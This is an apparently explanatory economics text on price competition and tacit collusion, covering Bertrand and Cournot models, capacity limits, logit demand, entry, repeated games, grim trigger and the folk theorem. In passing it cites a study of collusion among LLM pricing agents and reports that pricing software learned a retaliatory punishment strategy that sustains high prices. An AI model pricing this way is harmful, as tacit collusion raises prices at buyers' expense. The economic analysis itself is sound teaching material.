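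This chain of reasoning also requires much more of the firms than the two-action dilemma does. In round 1, a firm needs to know only its own payoffs and to treat every rival price as possible. In round 2, it must be sure that its rival has completed round 1. In round 3, it must be sure that its rival has completed round 2, and therefore that the rival was sure the firm itself had completed round 1. If prices are set in whole cents and the monopoly price is 50 cents, the chain has fifty rounds.

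Repeatedly removing weakly dominated prices also raises a logical problem, which Halpern and Pass (2008), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, take from a well-known textbook. A firm removes a weakly dominated price because its rival might charge anything, but in the next round it assumes the rival won't charge the prices already removed. Halpern and Pass describe a solution by Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, in which players treat the removed choices as infinitely unlikely, but not impossible. This makes the procedure consistent, but the firms still need to be almost certain of each other's reasoning.

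Uncertainty about a rival's price can change a firm's best price. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to charge 3/6 and 1/6. It then earns 4 on average at 2/6 but only 3.75 at 1/6, so it does best to stop undercutting at 2/6, one step above 1/6. In the two-action prisoner's dilemma, defecting is best whatever the firm believes about its rival.

People do often stop early in a related game, the Traveler's Dilemma. An airline has damaged two travellers' identical luggage, and each may claim any whole number of dollars from 2 to 100. If the claims are equal, the airline pays them in full. Otherwise, it pays both travellers the lower claim, plus 2 dollars for the one who made it and minus 2 dollars for the other. Claiming 99 weakly dominates claiming 100, and repeatedly removing dominated claims leaves only 2. Halpern and Pass report that when researchers invited members of the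 Game Theory Society to play, 45 of the 51 who took part named a single amount. Of these, 33 claimed 95 or more, and only three claimed 2. On average, a claim of 97 earned $85.09 and a claim of 2 earned $3.92.

These game theorists had little reason to undercut. A traveller who claims 99 against 100 gets only one dollar more than by matching the claim, and the other still receives 97, while a firm that undercuts may nearly double its profit and leave its rival with nothing. Halpern and Pass cite other experiments in which people facing a larger bonus and penalty started with much lower claims and soon claimed the minimum. Firms would therefore probably cut their prices further than the game theorists cut their claims.

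Halpern and Pass suggest a rule that lets a firm choose a price without predicting its rival's. A firm's regret is the gap between what it earns and the most it could have earned against the same rival price. The firm works out the largest regret each price could bring and picks the price for which this is smallest. In the seven-price market, the largest regret is 4 at a price of 1/6, 2.5 at 2/6 and 5 at 3/6, so both firms charge 2/6 and earn 4 each. But a firm that knew its rival followed this rule would charge 1/6 and earn 5. Halpern and Pass acknowledge the same problem in the Traveler's Dilemma, where their rule recommends claiming 97 although 96 is the better claim against 97.

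### Whether prices have to fall

If its rival stays at 3/6, a firm earns 8 instead of 4.5 in the current round by cutting its price, so each firm wants to cut now. Both firms still prefer a shared price of 3/6 to any lower one. People who call price competition a prisoner's dilemma often combine these two claims with a third, that prices must fall over time. The payoffs do not show this, because they describe a single round in which both firms choose at the same time. Rounds 1 to 3 in the table above are steps in an argument. Two firms that followed it to the end would charge 1/6 from the first day, so their prices would never fall.

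Predicting a falling price requires an assumption about how firms behave from one round to the next. If the firms take turns, and each gives the best reply to its rival's current price without thinking further ahead, the price falls from 3/6 to 2/6 to 1/6 and stays there. Firms that think ahead may behave differently. Maskin and Tirole let two patient firms take turns in this market, with the same seven prices and profits, and found more than one equilibrium. In one, the price stays at 3/6. In another, it falls step by step to zero and later jumps back up to 5/6. The firms face the same payoffs in both equilibria but have different expectations. Where the price falls, each firm cuts because it correctly expects its rival to cut anyway.

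## Positive margins without collusion

Firms that compete only once cannot punish each other later, so they cannot collude tacitly. They can still earn a positive margin, sometimes as large as a cartel's, if one of the assumptions behind the zero-profit result does not hold.

### Limited capacity

Wauthy (2014), in *From Bertrand to Cournot via Kreps and Scheinkman*, gives a small example of Edgeworth's limit on supply, with demand of 1 − p and no costs. One firm can make at most 3/4 of a unit, and the other has no limit. If both charge zero, each sells half a unit, which is within the first firm's limit. But if the unlimited firm raises its price, all the buyers go to the limited firm, which runs out. Some of the buyers it turns away will pay the higher price, so the unlimited firm earns a profit and a price of zero is no longer an equilibrium.

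Suppose the buyers willing to pay the most buy from the cheaper firm first. If the unlimited firm charges the higher price, p, it sells 1 − p − 3/4, or 1/4 − p. Its best price is 1/8, which earns it 1/64. The limited firm would respond by charging just under 1/8, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the price reached about 0.016. At that price, the unlimited firm earns only 1/64 from serving the whole market, so it would rather go back up to 1/8. No pair of fixed prices is stable, which is why Edgeworth expected the price to keep moving. In the modern version, both firms pick prices at random between about 0.016 and 0.125, and together they earn about 11 per cent of the monopoly profit.

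Tighter capacity limits lead to higher prices. If each firm can make only 1/4 of a unit, both charge 0.50 and sell out. A firm that cut its price would have nothing more to sell, and one that raised it to 0.60 would earn 0.09 instead of 0.125. Since 0.50 is also the monopoly price, the two firms charge what a cartel would, without colluding.

In practice, firms choose their capacity. Kreps and Scheinkman added this choice to the model in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes* (1983). Both firms build capacity at the same time, see what the other has built, and then name prices at the same time. If capacity costs 0.10 per unit and production costs nothing more, each firm builds 0.30 and charges 0.40. This is Cournot's result for firms with a marginal cost of 0.10, and it is the only equilibrium outcome. Together the firms earn 0.18, compared with about 0.20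 for a monopolist. If one firm built 0.31 instead, the price at which both sell out would drop to 0.39, and that firm's profit would fall slightly.

The result holds even if capacity is very cheap, as long as an extra unit costs something. If capacity is free, other equilibria exist, including one in which both firms build enough for the whole market and charge zero. Kreps and Scheinkman wanted to show that the outcome depends on when firms make their decisions and what they know by then, not to describe a real duopoly. They called it "witless to argue in the abstract" whether Cournot or Bertrand was right.

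The result also depends on the rationing rule, which determines who gets to buy from the cheaper firm when it cannot serve everyone. Dixon (1987), in *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry*, describes the two usual rules. Under the rule that Kreps and Scheinkman use, the higher-priced firm faces the industry's demand minus what the cheaper firm has sold, as it would if the buyers willing to pay the most bought from the cheaper firm first. Under Edgeworth's rule, buyers come in no particular order, and the higher-priced firm keeps the same fraction of total demand at every price.

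Suppose both firms have a capacity of 0.30 and charge the Cournot price of 0.40, so each earns revenue of 0.12. One firm then raises its price to 0.50. If the buyers willing to pay the most get the cheaper goods, that firm sells 0.20 and its revenue falls to 0.10. Under Edgeworth's rule, buyers arrive in random order, and the cheaper firm can serve half of them. The firm that raised its price then sells half of the 0.50 that buyers want at that price, and its revenue rises to 0.125. The Cournot price is therefore not an equilibrium under Edgeworth's rule.

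In *Long-Run Competition in Capacity, Short-Run Competition in Price, and the Cournot Model*, Davidson and Deneckere (1986) concluded that the Cournot outcome is unlikely and that competition tends to be tougher than in Cournot's model, with firms of unequal size charging different prices. According to Wauthy, the Cournot result also fails if the firms have different marginal costs or build capacity one after the other.

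Later work found conditions under which the Cournot result survives. The price rise from 0.40 to 0.50 is profitable because it increases total market revenue. *Elastic demand, sunk costs and the Kreps-Scheinkman extension of the Cournot model* finds that the result holds under both rationing rules, and any rule between them, if a higher price always reduces total revenue and firms pay all their costs in advance. Moreno and Ubeda (2006), in *Capacity precommitment and price competition yield the Cournot outcome*, do without a rationing rule. In their model, each firm names the lowest price it would accept, and all firms sell at the single price that balances supply and demand, much as power stations do in the Spanish electricity market. Every equilibrium without random choices then gives the Cournot outcome. The dispute is therefore mostly about the size of the margin.

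### Differentiated products

A price cut also wins fewer customers if the products differ. In 1929, Hotelling described shops at different points along a main street. A shop that lowers its price slightly gains only the customers who live about halfway between it and its rival. The logit model, now common in pricing research, applies the same idea to differences in taste.

In the logit model, each potential buyer picks one firm's product or buys nothing. The share of potential buyers who pick a given firm's product is s. The parameter μ measures how much buyers' tastes differ, so a larger μ means that fewer of them switch when a price changes. If a is the quality of each product and buying nothing has a value of zero, a firm that charges p has a share of

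s = e^((a − p)/μ) / (1 + the sum of e^((a − p)/μ) over all firms, each at its own price).

The firm's profit per potential buyer is (p − c)s. If it raises its price by a tiny amount, it gains s times that amount from the customers who stay. It also loses customers at a rate of s(1 − s)/μ, and each of them was worth p − c. At the best price, the gain equals the loss:

s = (p − c)s(1 − s)/μ, and therefore p = c + μ/(1 − s).

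*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) uses values that are now common in simulations of pricing software: two firms, a quality of 2, a cost of 1 and a μ of 0.25. The one-round equilibrium price is about 1.47, and each firm sells to 47 per cent of potential buyers. A firm that cut its price to 1.40 would raise its share to 54 per cent, but its profit per potential buyer would fall from 0.223 to 0.218.

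A monopolist that owned both products would lose money only when a customer stopped buying, not when one switched between the products. The condition therefore becomes p = c + μ/(1 − 2s), which gives a price of about 1.92. Without collusion, the two separate firms already earn about two thirds of the monopoly profit.

If μ were 0.05, the one-round price would be about 1.10, because the products would be nearly identical. Adding firms lowers the price less. With μ at 0.25, ten firms would still charge about 1.28, and the price would never fall below 1.25 however many firms there were.

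### Uninformed buyers and unknown costs

Undercutting attracts only buyers who notice the lower price. Suppose that in the market with demand 1 − p and no costs, half of the buyers compare both prices, a quarter know only one firm's price, and a quarter know only the other's. Each firm can earn 0.0625 by charging 0.50 and selling only to its own quarter. It will therefore never charge less than about 0.09, since below that price it would earn less than 0.0625 even if it won all the buyers who compare. In equilibrium, both firms pick prices at random between 0.09 and 0.50, and together they earn half the monopoly profit on average. Bagwell and Wolinsky discuss the theory of sales, which uses such random pricing to explain why shops cut prices from time to time.

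Margins can be even larger if every buyer must make an effort to see a second price. Suppose each buyer starts at one of two shops at random and expects both to charge 0.30. Either shop could charge slightly more without losing anyone, because the saving would not be worth the trip to the other shop. The same is true for any expected price below the monopoly price of 0.50. A price cut attracts nobody, since buyers see it only after they arrive. Both shops therefore charge the monopoly price, however little effort the trip takes.

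Firms can also earn a margin when they do not know each other's costs. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 1 for a single unit, and each of two firms has a cost that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each firm does best by charging halfway between its own cost and 1, so a firm with a cost of 0.40 charges 0.70. A higher price would make the sale less likely, and a lower one would give up too much profit when the rival's cost is high.

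In *Price competition under cost uncertainty*, Abbink and Brandts tested a market of this kind in the laboratory with two, three and four firms. Prices fell as the number of firms rose but stayed above marginal cost on average, as the theory predicts. The participants earned these margins even though they priced more aggressively than in the one-round model's equilibrium.

### Rising marginal cost

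Marginal cost rises with output if, for example, a factory has to pay overtime to make more. Suppose that making q units costs q², so marginal cost is 2q, and that a firm has to serve everyone who wants to buy at its price. If both firms charge 0.55, each earns about 0.073. A firm that undercuts slightly doubles its sales but quadruples its costs, and earns only about 0.045. A firm that raises its price loses all its customers. Both firms charging 0.55 is therefore an equilibrium.

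The same is true of every shared price from 1/3 to 0.60. Firms that colluded fully would charge 2/3 and earn 0.083 each, hardly more than the 0.080 they can earn at 0.60 in a single round. Wauthy traces this kind of result to work by Dastidar in 1995. At 0.50, price equals marginal cost, but each firm still earns 0.0625 because every unit before the last costs less to make.

Dixon proves that if firms may turn customers away and marginal cost rises smoothly, no set of fixed prices is an equilibrium. The only candidate is the competitive price, here 0.50, but a firm can raise its price to 0.56 and earn about 0.070 because its rival doesn't want to serve more customers at 0.50. Burguet and Sákovics (2016), in *Bertrand and the long run*, find a single equilibrium if firms can quote each buyer a personal price. Firms then behave as if they had no influence over the price, but they still make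 a profit.

In *24* (2008), Abbink and Brandts used an experiment to examine which price firms settle on when many prices are equilibria. Groups of two, three and four identical firms with rising marginal costs set prices repeatedly. Average prices were lower in the larger groups, which they attributed to less collusion. In markets with more than two firms, the most common price was 24, well above the competitive level, although no standard theory of equilibrium singles out that price.

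A simple model in which firms imitate each other produces a price of 24 for a while, but it predicts that prices will eventually fall to the competitive level. Because the same firms met repeatedly, the experiment cannot rule out collusion in every group. But the one-round game has so many equilibria that a price above marginal cost is not evidence of collusion.

Argenton and Müller (2012), in *Collusion in experimental bertrand duopolies with convex costs*, found no sign that similar firms collude more easily in duopolies with rising marginal costs, contrary to common belief. If anything, firms with different costs reached higher prices.

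### Entry

The number of firms also depends on how hard they expect to compete. *Entry Games and Free Entry Equilibria* (2019) models this as a two-stage game in which firms decide whether to enter and then compete. Suppose entry costs 0.05, demand is 1 − p, the goods are identical and there are no other costs. If two firms enter, they undercut each other until the price is zero, and each loses 0.05. Once one firm has entered, a second stays out because it expects this price competition. The single seller then charges the monopoly price of 0.50 and earns 0.20 after paying for entry.

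If the two firms decide at the same time and cannot coordinate, there is also an equilibrium in which each enters with a probability of 80 per cent and makes no profit on average. Both enter 64 per cent of the time and sell at a price of zero, while 32 per cent of the time only one enters and charges the monopoly price.

Free entry can bring profit close to zero while price stays well above marginal cost. If three firms enter and compete as in Cournot's model, the price is 0.25 and each firm earns 0.0625, or 0.0125 after paying the entry cost of 0.05. A fourth firm stays out because its entry would reduce each firm's earnings to 0.04, less than the cost of entry. In Bertrand's model, profit is zero because the margin is zero. Low profits therefore do not show that prices are close to marginal cost.

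### The benchmark for collusion

Because margins have many other causes, economists measure collusion from the one-round equilibrium of the actual market rather than from cost. If two firms in the logit market charge 1.60, their price is 65 per cent of the way from cost to the monopoly price, but only 28 per cent of the way from the one-round equilibrium price of 1.47. Garra judges pricing software by the second measure. Capacity limits and differentiation also affect how patient firms must be to sustain collusion, because they change both the gain from undercutting and the harshness of any punishment.

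The benchmark is often hard to find. In the example with rising marginal cost, it is a range from 1/3 to 0.60, so an investigator could not distinguish firms that secretly agreed on 0.60 from firms that reached it without agreeing. When firms choose prices at random, one high price does not prove collusion, and the investigator would have to compare the whole pattern of prices with the predicted one. Many real markets have both differentiated products and limited capacity, and Wauthy writes that economists are "almost completely ignorant" about random pricing in such markets.

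The benchmark also depends on which decisions an investigator takes as given. Two firms that can make only 1/4 of a unit each will charge the monopoly price of 0.50 without colluding on price. But if capacity costs almost nothing, firms that competed when choosing capacity would have built about 1/3 each and charged about 0.33. If they agreed to build less, they colluded on capacity before setting prices.

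## What repetition can sustain

When the same firms compete repeatedly, a firm that cuts its price today may lose profit later if its rivals retaliate. The effect of this threat depends on whether the firms know which round will be the last. If they do, and the single round has only one equilibrium, repetition doesn't change the outcome. If they don't, patient firms can sustain any price from cost, which yields zero profit, up to the monopoly price.

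### A known last round

Suppose two firms sell the same product at the same cost, can charge any price, and know that they will set prices exactly ten times. In *Tacit Collusion*, Machado analyzes this market by backward induction, which means solving the last round first and then working back to the start. In round 10, neither firm can be punished later, so both price at cost, as they would in a single round. In round 9, both know that round 10 will bring no profit whatever they do now, so a price cut loses them no later profit, and both price at cost again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and the result would be the same with a thousand rounds.

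This result concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every history of play, including histories the strategies would never produce. The requirement rules out threats a firm would not want to carry out, such as selling at a loss. Ishii and Notsu (2026), in *An evolutionary approach to the Bertrand paradox in finitely repeated games*, replace this requirement with a weaker test of stability from evolutionary game theory. Many price paths pass this test even when firms know which round is last and the single-round game has only one equilibrium.

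### More than one way to end

Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna showed in 1985 that firms can collude using credible threats even when they know which round is the last, if the game played once has several equilibria. The firms can then plan to finish in a good equilibrium and threaten to finish in a bad one if anyone undercuts.

Suppose buyers want one unit in total, there are no costs, and two firms can charge only whole numbers from 0 to 5. As before, when buyers want the same quantity at every price, two firms can stay up to two steps above cost, so the single round has an equilibrium where both charge 0, one where both charge 1 and one where both charge 2. At 2, each earns 1. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same market in a laboratory experiment, except that its buyers pay at most 4.

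Now let the firms play two rounds, without discounting. They plan to charge 2 in the last round if nobody has cut the price before, and 0 if somebody has. A cut in the first round therefore costs a firm 1 in the second. The table shows which first-round prices this threat can protect:

| Shared price in round 1 | Profit of each firm | Profit from cutting by 1 | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
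| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.5 |

The firms can barely sustain a price of 4 and cannot sustain 5. With a third round, they can charge 5, then 4, then 2, because undercutting in the first round would gain a firm 1.5 but cost it 3 later.

Small price steps do not remove this possibility. With demand of 1 − p, no costs and prices in whole cents, both firms charging 1 cent and both charging zero are equilibria of the single round. The difference between them is about half a cent of profit for each firm, which is enough to protect a price of 2 cents in the round before. The profits at risk roughly double with each further step back, so two firms that do not discount can follow this schedule:

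| Rounds left, counting this one | 6 or more | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared price in cents | 50 | 23 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

In a game of a hundred rounds, the firms charge the monopoly price 95 times. The scheme depends entirely on the threat to set a price of exactly zero, which is a weakly dominated choice, so a firm might doubt that its rival would carry it out.

Rising marginal costs make a stronger threat available, because the single round then has equilibria with very different profits. Stähler's *Profits in pure Bertrand oligopolies* considers finite repetition for this reason. In the earlier example, where making q units costs q², each firm earns 0.08 at the highest equilibrium price, 0.60, and nothing at the lowest, 1/3. A firm that undercuts the fully collusive price of 2/3 earns 0.111 instead of 0.083, a gain of 0.028. But if undercutting lowers the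 price in a second round from 0.60 to 1/3, the firm loses 0.08 in that round, so two rounds are enough to sustain full collusion in the first.

### Doubts about the rival

Backward induction also requires firms to be certain of each other's reasoning. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a small doubt about the rival can sustain cooperation for much of a finite game.

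Suppose the two firms in the seven-price market can charge only 3/6 or 1/6 and compete for ten rounds. Some firms might keep to 3/6 as long as their rival does, perhaps out of habit. Against such a rival, a firm earns 45 by charging 3/6 throughout. If it charges 1/6 throughout, it earns 5 in the first round and 2.5 in each of the other nine, or 27.5 in all. A firm that tries 3/6 once against a rival that always charges 1/6 loses only 2.5. If these were the only possibilities, trying the high price would pay whenever the chance of meeting a cooperative rival was above one in eight.

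A calculating firm then has a reason to imitate a cooperative one, because its first price cut would reveal what it is and end the high prices. It cuts only near the end, when the remaining profit is too small to be worth protecting. In a long enough game, even a tiny chance that the rival is cooperative can have this effect. However, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that the result depends on what kind of odd behaviour the firms suspect. Even if that behaviour is arbitrarily unlikely, varying it can produce every outcome that is possible in a game without an end.

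Roy Radner proposed a simpler explanation in 1986: players may be content with nearly the highest profit they could earn. Two firms that charge 3/6 in each of a thousand rounds earn 4,500 each. A firm that undercut in the last round would earn 3.5 more, a gain of less than 0.1 per cent.

People cooperate in finite games in the laboratory, and they learn to stop only slowly. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In the new experiment, students played a prisoner's dilemma of four or eight rounds with one partner, then switched partners, and repeated this 20 or 30 times. Half faced a large temptation to defect, and half a smaller one.

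With experience, participants increasingly used threshold strategies, in which they cooperated until a planned round, as long as their partner did too, and then defected. The best response to a partner who plans to defect from round 7 is to defect from round 6, so the threshold should move earlier, and it did, but slowly. In the eight-round game with the smaller temptation, cooperation in the last rounds fell with experience, while cooperation in the first round rose to nearly 90 per cent. Embrey and colleagues used the same data to simulate longer learning and found that substantial cooperation could last well beyond 30 games.

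They also tested the common view that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. They compared an eight-round game with a large temptation to defect and a four-round game with a smaller one, choosing the payoffs so that players needed the same confidence in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation was about the same in both, mostly between 40 and 60 per cent. A longer game therefore seems to help mainly because more future profit is at stake.

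Price competition is usually less favourable to cooperation than these games. If two firms choose between 3/6 and 2/6 for eight rounds, a firm that always charges 3/6 earns 36 against a fully cooperative rival. A firm that cuts at once earns 8 in the first round and 4 in each of the other seven, also for a total of 36. Even a firm that fully trusted its rival would therefore have no reason to hold its price, unless the rival would punish a cut with a price below 2/6.

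### No known last round

Most firms do not know when they will compete for the last time. They may expect the market to close one day, but as long as another round is always possible, there is no known final round from which to start backward induction.

Suppose n firms with equal costs sell the same product and follow the grim trigger strategy. All charge the collusive price until anyone cuts it, and then all price at cost for ever. If their total profit at the collusive price is π per round, each firm's share is π/n, and a firm with discount factor δ that never cuts expects

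π/n × (1 + δ + δ² + ...) = (π/n)/(1 − δ).

A firm that undercuts slightly takes almost all of π once and earns nothing afterwards. It prefers to keep the price up if

(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, and therefore δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threat is credible, because when every firm expects the others to price at cost for ever, none can gain by charging anything else.

The right-hand side, 1 − 1/n, is the critical discount factor. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, also express it as the highest interest rate per round at which collusion is possible:

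| Number of firms | Critical discount factor | Highest interest rate per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% |

An extra firm makes collusion harder because each firm's share of the collusive profit is smaller, so it has less to lose in a price war and can take more from the others by undercutting. If the discount factor δ is 0.6, two firms can keep the monopoly price forever, but three cannot.

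Total profit π appears on both sides of the condition and cancels out. The threshold therefore does not depend on demand, and it is the same for a price one cent above cost as for the monopoly price. Firms patient enough to sustain any price above cost can sustain the monopoly price. They need more patience only to sustain prices above the monopoly price, because a firm could then undercut to the monopoly price and earn more than the total profit at the agreed price. With demand of 1 − p and no costs, two firms need a discount factor of 0.52 to sustain a price of 0.60.

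This exact equality depends on firms being able to undercut by a tiny amount. On Normann and colleagues' price grid, a firm must cut its price by a quarter to undercut 4 and by a third to undercut 3, so grim trigger works from a discount factor of 1/3 for a price of 4 and from 1/4 for a price of 3. The equality also fails when firms' products or costs differ. Ivaldi and colleagues note that, usually, very impatient firms cannot sustain collusion, very patient firms can sustain the monopoly price, and firms in between can sustain higher prices the more patient they are.

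### Below the threshold

Firms with a discount factor below 1 − 1/n cannot sustain collusion even with changing prices or unequal shares, at least if they do not choose prices at random. For example, it does not help to take turns serving the market or to promise each other higher prices later.

If the discount factor δ is below 1 − 1/n, no equilibrium gives the n firms a positive total profit in any round. Let π be the highest total profit in any round of an equilibrium. In that round, each firm could take almost all of π by undercutting, and could then guarantee itself at least zero for the rest of the game. Each firm must therefore expect at least π from following the equilibrium, so together they must expect at least nπ. But no later round brings more than π, so their combined profits from that round on are worth at most π/(1 − δ). When δ is below 1 − 1/n, this is less than nπ unless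 π is zero. If profits keep rising towards a ceiling without reaching it, the same comparison works in a round close enough to the ceiling.

With two firms and a discount factor of 0.4, for example, the discounted profits from collusion total at most 1.67π. The firms would need 2π between them to resist undercutting, so no division of the profits can sustain collusion.

### Why harsher punishment does not help

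In many games, players can do better with a harsher punishment than grim trigger. Cournot's two spring owners are an example. In the units of the seven-price market, each earns 4.5 by sharing the monopoly output, about 5.06 by overproducing once, and 4 in the one-round equilibrium. If they use grim trigger, punishing overproduction by returning to that equilibrium forever, they need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to sustain the monopoly output.

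The owners need much less patience if they punish cheating with one very bad round instead. After either owner cheats, each sells 5/12 for one round, which pushes the price down to 1/6 and profits to 2.5, and then both return to the monopoly output. If either owner doesn't carry out the punishment, they repeat the bad round. This plan works if the discount factor is at least 0.28. Dilip Abreu showed that, in general, players can sustain the widest range of outcomes by threatening each deviator with the equilibrium that is worst for that player.

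When firms sell the same product and compete on price, no punishment is harsher than grim trigger. A firm can always refuse to sell below cost, so its rivals cannot hold it below zero profit, and grim trigger already reduces a deviator's profit to zero from the next round on. A longer or harsher price war therefore cannot lower the threshold of 1 − 1/n.

A milder punishment may be enough for firms well above it. Suppose the firms price at cost for T rounds after a cut and then return to the collusive price. The cut gains a firm (n − 1)π/n at once and costs it π/n in each of the T rounds, so the punishment deters it if

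δ + δ² + ... + δ^T ≥ n − 1.

With two firms, one round of punishment is never enough to deter undercutting, because a loss tomorrow counts for less than an equal gain today. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor is at least 0.62. With ten firms, deterrence takes at least ten rounds.

When firms choose from a coarse grid of prices, one round of punishment can be enough to sustain collusion. The pricing software that Normann and colleagues study learned to respond to a cut from 4 by charging 1 for one round, then to return to 4 once both firms had charged 1. This strategy is an equilibrium when the discount factor is at least 2/3, compared with 1/3 for grim trigger. It therefore requires more patient firms, but a mistaken price cut does not end collusion permanently.

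### The folk theorem

The possibility of collusion above the threshold is an example of a much more general result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, they can sustain, as an equilibrium of the repeated game, any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on that player. It is called the "folk" theorem because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published it.

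In that early version, players could threaten punishments that they would not want to carry out. James Friedman showed in the 1970s that the threat of returning to a one-round equilibrium is credible and supports any outcome that every player prefers to that equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to harsher punishments. Their extension needs no further conditions for two players, but with more players, the possible payoffs must vary enough that each player can be rewarded separately for helping to punish another.

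For identical products, Friedman's simple threat is enough, because the one-round equilibrium gives each firm the least it can be made to accept. Two patient firms can charge the monopoly price, any lower price down to cost, or prices that change from week to week under a plan. They can also divide the profit unevenly, as long as each firm's share is at least 1 − δ. With a discount factor δ of 0.9, one of them could have nine tenths of the market.

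The theorem therefore gives very little information about margins. Once δ reaches 1 − 1/n, the same firms in the same market can earn any total profit from zero to the monopoly profit in equilibrium. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not predict which equilibrium will emerge.

### A condition that almost always holds

The threshold also seems far too low. Suppose firms see each other's prices every day and the interest rate is 10 per cent a year. The daily discount factor is then about 0.99974, so the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n holds for up to 3,830 firms. If firms took a month to notice a price cut and respond, the condition would still hold for up to 126 firms.

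Glenn Ellison makes this point in a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he judges the model numerically wrong because nobody expects a hundred firms with a month's delay to charge the monopoly price. The calculation shows that impatience can rarely explain why firms fail to collude, though it does not refute the logic of grim trigger. A market with five sellers and visible prices easily meets the model's condition for collusion, whether its margins are high or close to zero.

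Most failures to collude must therefore be due to something the model leaves out. Ellison thinks the most important omission is that firms often cannot see their rivals' price cuts. The model also assumes that no new firm will enter and that each firm already knows which strategy the others are following.

### What moves the threshold

The critical discount factor is still useful for comparing markets, because a change that raises it also makes collusion more fragile. Let C be a firm's profit per round when all collude, D its profit in the round in which it cheats, and N its profit per round after collusion has broken down. The firm does not cheat if

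C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ), and therefore δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The top of the fraction is what the firm gains by cheating, and the bottom is how far its profit then falls. For identical products, C is π/n, D is π and N is zero, so the fraction is again 1 − 1/n.

If the rivals need L rounds to respond, the cheating firm keeps the whole market for that long, and the condition for collusion becomes δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n. At 10 per cent annual interest, two firms can collude even if a response takes seven years. The longest delay that still allows collusion is about 13 months for ten firms and about 38 days for a hundred.

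A customer who orders rarely can also delay punishment. Ellison gives the example of fighter jets, which a government might order once every 15 years. At 10 per cent interest, a unit of profit from the next order is worth only 0.24 today, so even two manufacturers could not collude. Ivaldi and colleagues report that the United States government has bought vaccines in bulk to break up collusion. Larger, rarer orders make undercutting more tempting and postpone the punishment for it.

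**Growth, entry and innovation.** Collusion is easier when future profits are large compared with today's. The formulas that Ivaldi and colleagues derive for two firms give these values for a rate or probability of 10 per cent per round:

| Change in the market | Critical discount factor | At 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Demand grows at rate g | 1/(2(1 + g)) | 0.45 |
| With probability μ, a firm enters for one round and prices at cost | 1/(2 − μ) | 0.53 |
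| With probability ρ, an innovator drives out both firms for good | 1/(2(1 − ρ)) | 0.56 |

Competition authorities have often treated market growth as an obstacle to collusion, contrary to the first row of the table. Ivaldi and colleagues suggest that growing markets also attract entrants, so growth favours collusion only where a barrier such as a patent keeps them out.

**Unequal firms.** Suppose buyers will pay up to 1, and two firms have marginal costs of 0 and 0.20. The low-cost firm loses less from a price war because it can still sell to everyone at just under 0.20. If the firms charge 1 and split the market equally, the low-cost firm will cheat unless its discount factor is at least 0.625. The firms can lower this minimum to 0.56 by giving the low-cost firm a larger share, but no further, because the high-cost firm would then cheat. If the high-cost firm's marginal cost were 0.60 instead,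 the low-cost firm would earn more from competition than from half of the collusive profit, and would refuse an equal split however patient it was. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a better product poses the same problem as one with lower costs.

A firm may also be unusually impatient. If two of three firms have a discount factor of 0.9, each will collude for as little as a tenth of the market. This leaves 80 per cent for the third, which is enough for it to collude even if its discount factor is only 0.2. In principle, patient firms can secure the cooperation of a very impatient one by giving it a larger share, but it is hard to imagine the firms arranging such unequal shares without talking to each other.

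**Contact in several markets.** If two firms meet in two identical markets, both the gain from cheating and the punishment double, so the threshold stays the same. Contact helps when the markets differ. Suppose two firms are alone in one market and face a third firm in another market of the same size. The second market alone would need a discount factor of at least 2/3 to sustain collusion. But in the first market, the two firms would lose more from punishment than they would gain by cheating, and the difference can offset their temptation to cheat in the second. They leave the third firm a share of 1 − δ, just enough to keep it from cheating, and divide the remaining δ equally. Each then earns (1 + δ)π/2 per round from both markets, and could take 2π once by cheating in both. Setting (1 + δ)/2 ≥ 2(1 − δ) gives a threshold of 3/5, so firms with a discount factor between 3/5 and 2/3 can collude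 in both markets only because they meet in both.

A firm with limited capacity gains less by cheating, but it is also less able to punish others. Suppose buyers together want one unit and will all pay the same maximum price. If three firms can each make half a unit, the critical discount factor is 1/3, compared with 2/3 without capacity limits. It is lower because a cheating firm can't take the whole market, while the other two can still serve every buyer in a price war.

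Unequal capacities make collusion harder because the larger firm can take more of the market by cheating, and the smaller one can do little to punish it. In a formula that Ivaldi and colleagues take from work by Olivier Compte and co-authors, the discount factor needed to sustain collusion equals the larger firm's share of total capacity. Two firms that can each make 0.6 units need a discount factor of 0.5. If one can make 0.9 and the other 0.3, they need 0.75, although total capacity is the same.

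**Differentiated products.** Differences between products also reduce both the gain from a price cut and the damage that a price war can do, and the balance can go either way. In the logit market with two firms, a quality of 2 and a cost of 1, the critical discount factor for the joint monopoly price changes with μ, the measure of how much buyers' tastes differ:

| μ | Collusive profit C | Profit from cheating D | One-round profit N | Critical discount factor |
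|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.422 | 0.705 | 0.050 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.337 | 0.412 | 0.223 | 0.39 |
| 0.50 | 0.344 | 0.378 | 0.299 | 0.44 |

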